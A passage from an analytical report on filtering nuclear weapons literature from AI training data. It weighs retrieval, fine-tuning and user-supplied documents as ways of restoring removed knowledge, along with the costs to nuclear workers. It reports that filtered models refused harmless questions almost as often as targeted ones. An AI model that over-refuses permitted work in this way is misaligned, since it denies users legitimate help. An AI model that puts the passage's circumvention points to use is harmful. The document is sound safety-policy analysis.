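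The questions came from a public collection that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so Anthropic's 33% is not evidence that the model lost any nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's check on neighbouring harmless subjects also used biology and chemistry, so it can't show whether the filter damaged knowledge of reactors. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Amazon used the same collection to test for weapons knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

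Roland and colleagues trained models with and without about 40 million tokens of nuclear physics papers, partly from the US Department of Energy's public research collection, and measured how well each model predicted similar text. But they averaged the main results over several subjects, and nuclear physics is much broader than weapon design. The study shows that a developer can filter nuclear physics out of training data, but it didn't measure how much that would reduce anyone's chance of building a weapon.

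### What a filtered model can still read and work out

The main objection to filtering is that a model can look up information that was removed from its training data. A model with retrieval searches the web or another collection of documents while answering and reads the results. If the nuclear documents stay online, a filtered model with web search can find them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 biology questions. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. But the researchers had designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the passage. The test shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from repeating information it is given. A harder test would require a model to combine ten difficult documents on a subject missing from its training data, and the filter might matter more there.

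Other research suggests that models can get better at making up for missing knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to memorise fewer facts used retrieved text better and made better decisions about when to search. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learned during its initial training to write search queries to fill gaps in its knowledge. Both methods were designed to make models more accurate, but they would also make filtering less useful wherever the removed documents are easy to find.

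A developer can remove a history of bomb design much more easily than the general physics behind it, because that physics also appears in textbooks on reactors, medicine and astronomy. A model that keeps the physics might reconstruct some of what the filter removed, much as the Livermore physicists tried to work out a bomb design from unclassified sources.

Filtering also removes only some of the help people fear. A model that had never read about weapons could still repair a program, check algebra or point out a contradiction in a document the user supplied. These abilities come from training in programming, mathematics and general science, and a developer can't remove them without ruining the product.

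#### What filtering still takes away

People who favour filtering can reply that a model trained on the literature is more useful than one that has to look everything up. Its answers can include relevant facts the user didn't know to ask about, or point out errors in a retrieved document. After Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model usually gave incoherent or incorrect answers to ordinary health questions. A novice using a model that was as poor on nuclear weapons would have to find and choose the documents, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

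A company that runs a model on its own computers can also limit what the model retrieves. It could block certain sites, or let only trusted users search specialised collections, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. It can also check searches for dangerous patterns, much as Anthropic's classifier checks conversations. Filtering supports these measures because the model then has to search for information it would otherwise have learned in training.

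But blocking retrieval doesn't stop a user from finding a document and pasting it into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably gives limited uplift anyway, because the user could search without it. That is true if the hard part is finding the document, but the argument is much less convincing if the hard part is understanding it, since the model can also explain it.

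### Models that anyone can download

The case for filtering is strongest for models whose weights are public, because filtering is one of the few protections that stay with every copy. The developer can't monitor conversations on someone else's computer, enforce a refusal or recall the copies. Whatever the model learned in training is also available offline, without a web search that an internet company or the police might notice.

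Filtering gets the least support from other safeguards when people can download the model. A company can restrict retrieval on its own service, but not on a user's own computer, where the user can supply documents or fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a training method called circuit breaking complemented filtering by making models worse at using dangerous biology text supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

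Filtering a downloadable model therefore mainly delays people who have neither the documents nor the skill to train it further. That includes many novices, who may never notice what is missing from the model. A government with its own AI specialists could cheaply restore the missing material and add its own secret documents. The filter might give some protection against a small group if none of its members knows how to adapt a model.

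The effect of filtering also depends on what other developers do. If one company filters its model and a rival publishes an equally capable one without filtering, a determined user can choose the rival's. Filtering would then reduce uplift only for people who didn't know about the other model or couldn't run it.

Outsiders know little about how developers handle nuclear weapons literature in training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data of its downloadable model for harmful content, in particular hazardous biological knowledge. It also quotes Stella Biderman, a co-author of the study *Deep Ignorance*, who called the leading companies "incredibly secretive" about training. EleutherAI, the non-profit that helped run the study, notes in its summary that none of the companies that report filtering for safety describe their methods. Without a description of the filter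 or a test of the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter covers weapons literature or how well it works.

Some developers consider nuclear risk unimportant for their models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of medium-sized downloadable models, leaves nuclear weapons out of its safety tests because it is hard to get the components, assemble them and deliver the weapon. This argument is reasonable for the attacker the tests assumed, who works at home, but it doesn't cover a state that downloads the same model.

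### Costs to legitimate work

Filtering could make models less useful to people who work on reactors, nuclear medicine or arms control, because weapons literature overlaps with all three. An inspector needs to know how past weapons programmes hid their work, and a historian may need the documents that a filter would remove first. The Frontier Model Forum mentions predicting when nuclear plants need maintenance and improving medical images as benefits of AI. Filtering would have little effect on such systems, which learn mainly from plant sensors or scans, but it could have a larger effect on a chatbot's answers to an engineer's questions about reactor fuel.

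No public study seems to have measured how this filtering affects nuclear workers. In other fields, filtering mostly weakens a model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the one removed. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, the loss on biology questions was about a third as large as on medical questions, and the loss on general questions was close to zero. Their broad filter removed a fifth of all training text. Anthropic's narrower filter caused no significant drop in biology and chemistry performance, but it also removed far less of the harmful knowledge.

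If the same holds for nuclear subjects, filtering would harm a model's knowledge of reactor physics much more than its knowledge of history or law. A developer could reduce the damage by removing passages instead of whole documents, but someone would have to decide which passages were dangerous. Officials with access to secrets are the best judges, but the no-comment rule restricts the lists they can make. A list of general subjects would reveal less but remove more harmless text.

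In Ji and Boriskina's test with radiation software, the model could write new simulations only when it had the documentation. This suggests that an engineer whose model had lost specialised knowledge could recover much of it by supplying the right manual. Filtering therefore hinders legitimate users less, but it is also less effective against malicious users, because they can supply documentation too.

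A filtered model may also become harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. When whole documents had been removed from the training data, the model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. When only medical words and phrases had been removed, the model learned to tell the two apart well. Filtered models were still poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model that knew little about any nuclear subject might similarly refuse a question about reactor safety because it couldn't distinguish it from one about weapons.

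Giving trusted users an unfiltered model would avoid some of these drawbacks, but training a separate model for each group is expensive. Roland and colleagues' removable parts may reduce that expense. In their experiment, one model could work with or without each of four specialised subjects, for about a fifth of the cost of training five separate filtered models. A company could switch on the nuclear part for a reactor laboratory and delete it before releasing the model to the public. The company would still have to decide who deserves access, and a student or journalist might find it hard to qualify.

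*Position* (2026) warns that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because the methods that filter hazardous material from training data can also remove historical events or viewpoints. A government could, for example, label accounts of its own nuclear accidents or weapons tests as hazardous information. Filtering public datasets can also affect other developers' models without their knowledge.

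### What each view of uplift implies

If the redundancy argument is fully correct, and a model gives people nothing they can't already get from public text, then filtering that text out of its training data would not improve safety and would still disadvantage engineers and historians. A developer that filters nuclear literature for safety is therefore acting as though ready access to it might help someone, even if it also tells the public that the information is freely available.

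Under the bottleneck argument, filtering could be more useful. In the earlier worked example, a model that helped only with building the device raised a group's total chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If filtering removed half of that gain, the chance would fall to 1.5 in 10,000. Using Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for an attack, this reduction would be worth $200 million for each group that tried. If the group could restore the lost help by uploading a few documents, the benefit would be close to zero.

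A filter could remove careful technical histories and leave popular accounts that repeat one another's errors. The model would then make more mistakes, which people who count on its unreliability as a safeguard might welcome. Those mistakes might mislead someone trying to build a weapon, but they would also make the model worse for students.

If models help by combining and explaining sources, filtering is most useful when the user doesn't know which sources to supply. It is much less useful if models help by calculating or correcting errors, because the model keeps those skills. Removing old documents on weapon design would do little for analysts who worry mainly about theft. They would want to limit what models can find out about nuclear facilities.

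The disagreement over filtering is partly a disagreement over uplift, and one experiment could test both. Researchers could give similar groups of people either a filtered or an unfiltered model, each with and without web search, and set them the same civilian technical problems. If people with search did equally well with both models, filtering would add little for models connected to the web. If they did much worse with the filtered model, that would suggest search doesn't fully make up for the knowledge that filtering removes.
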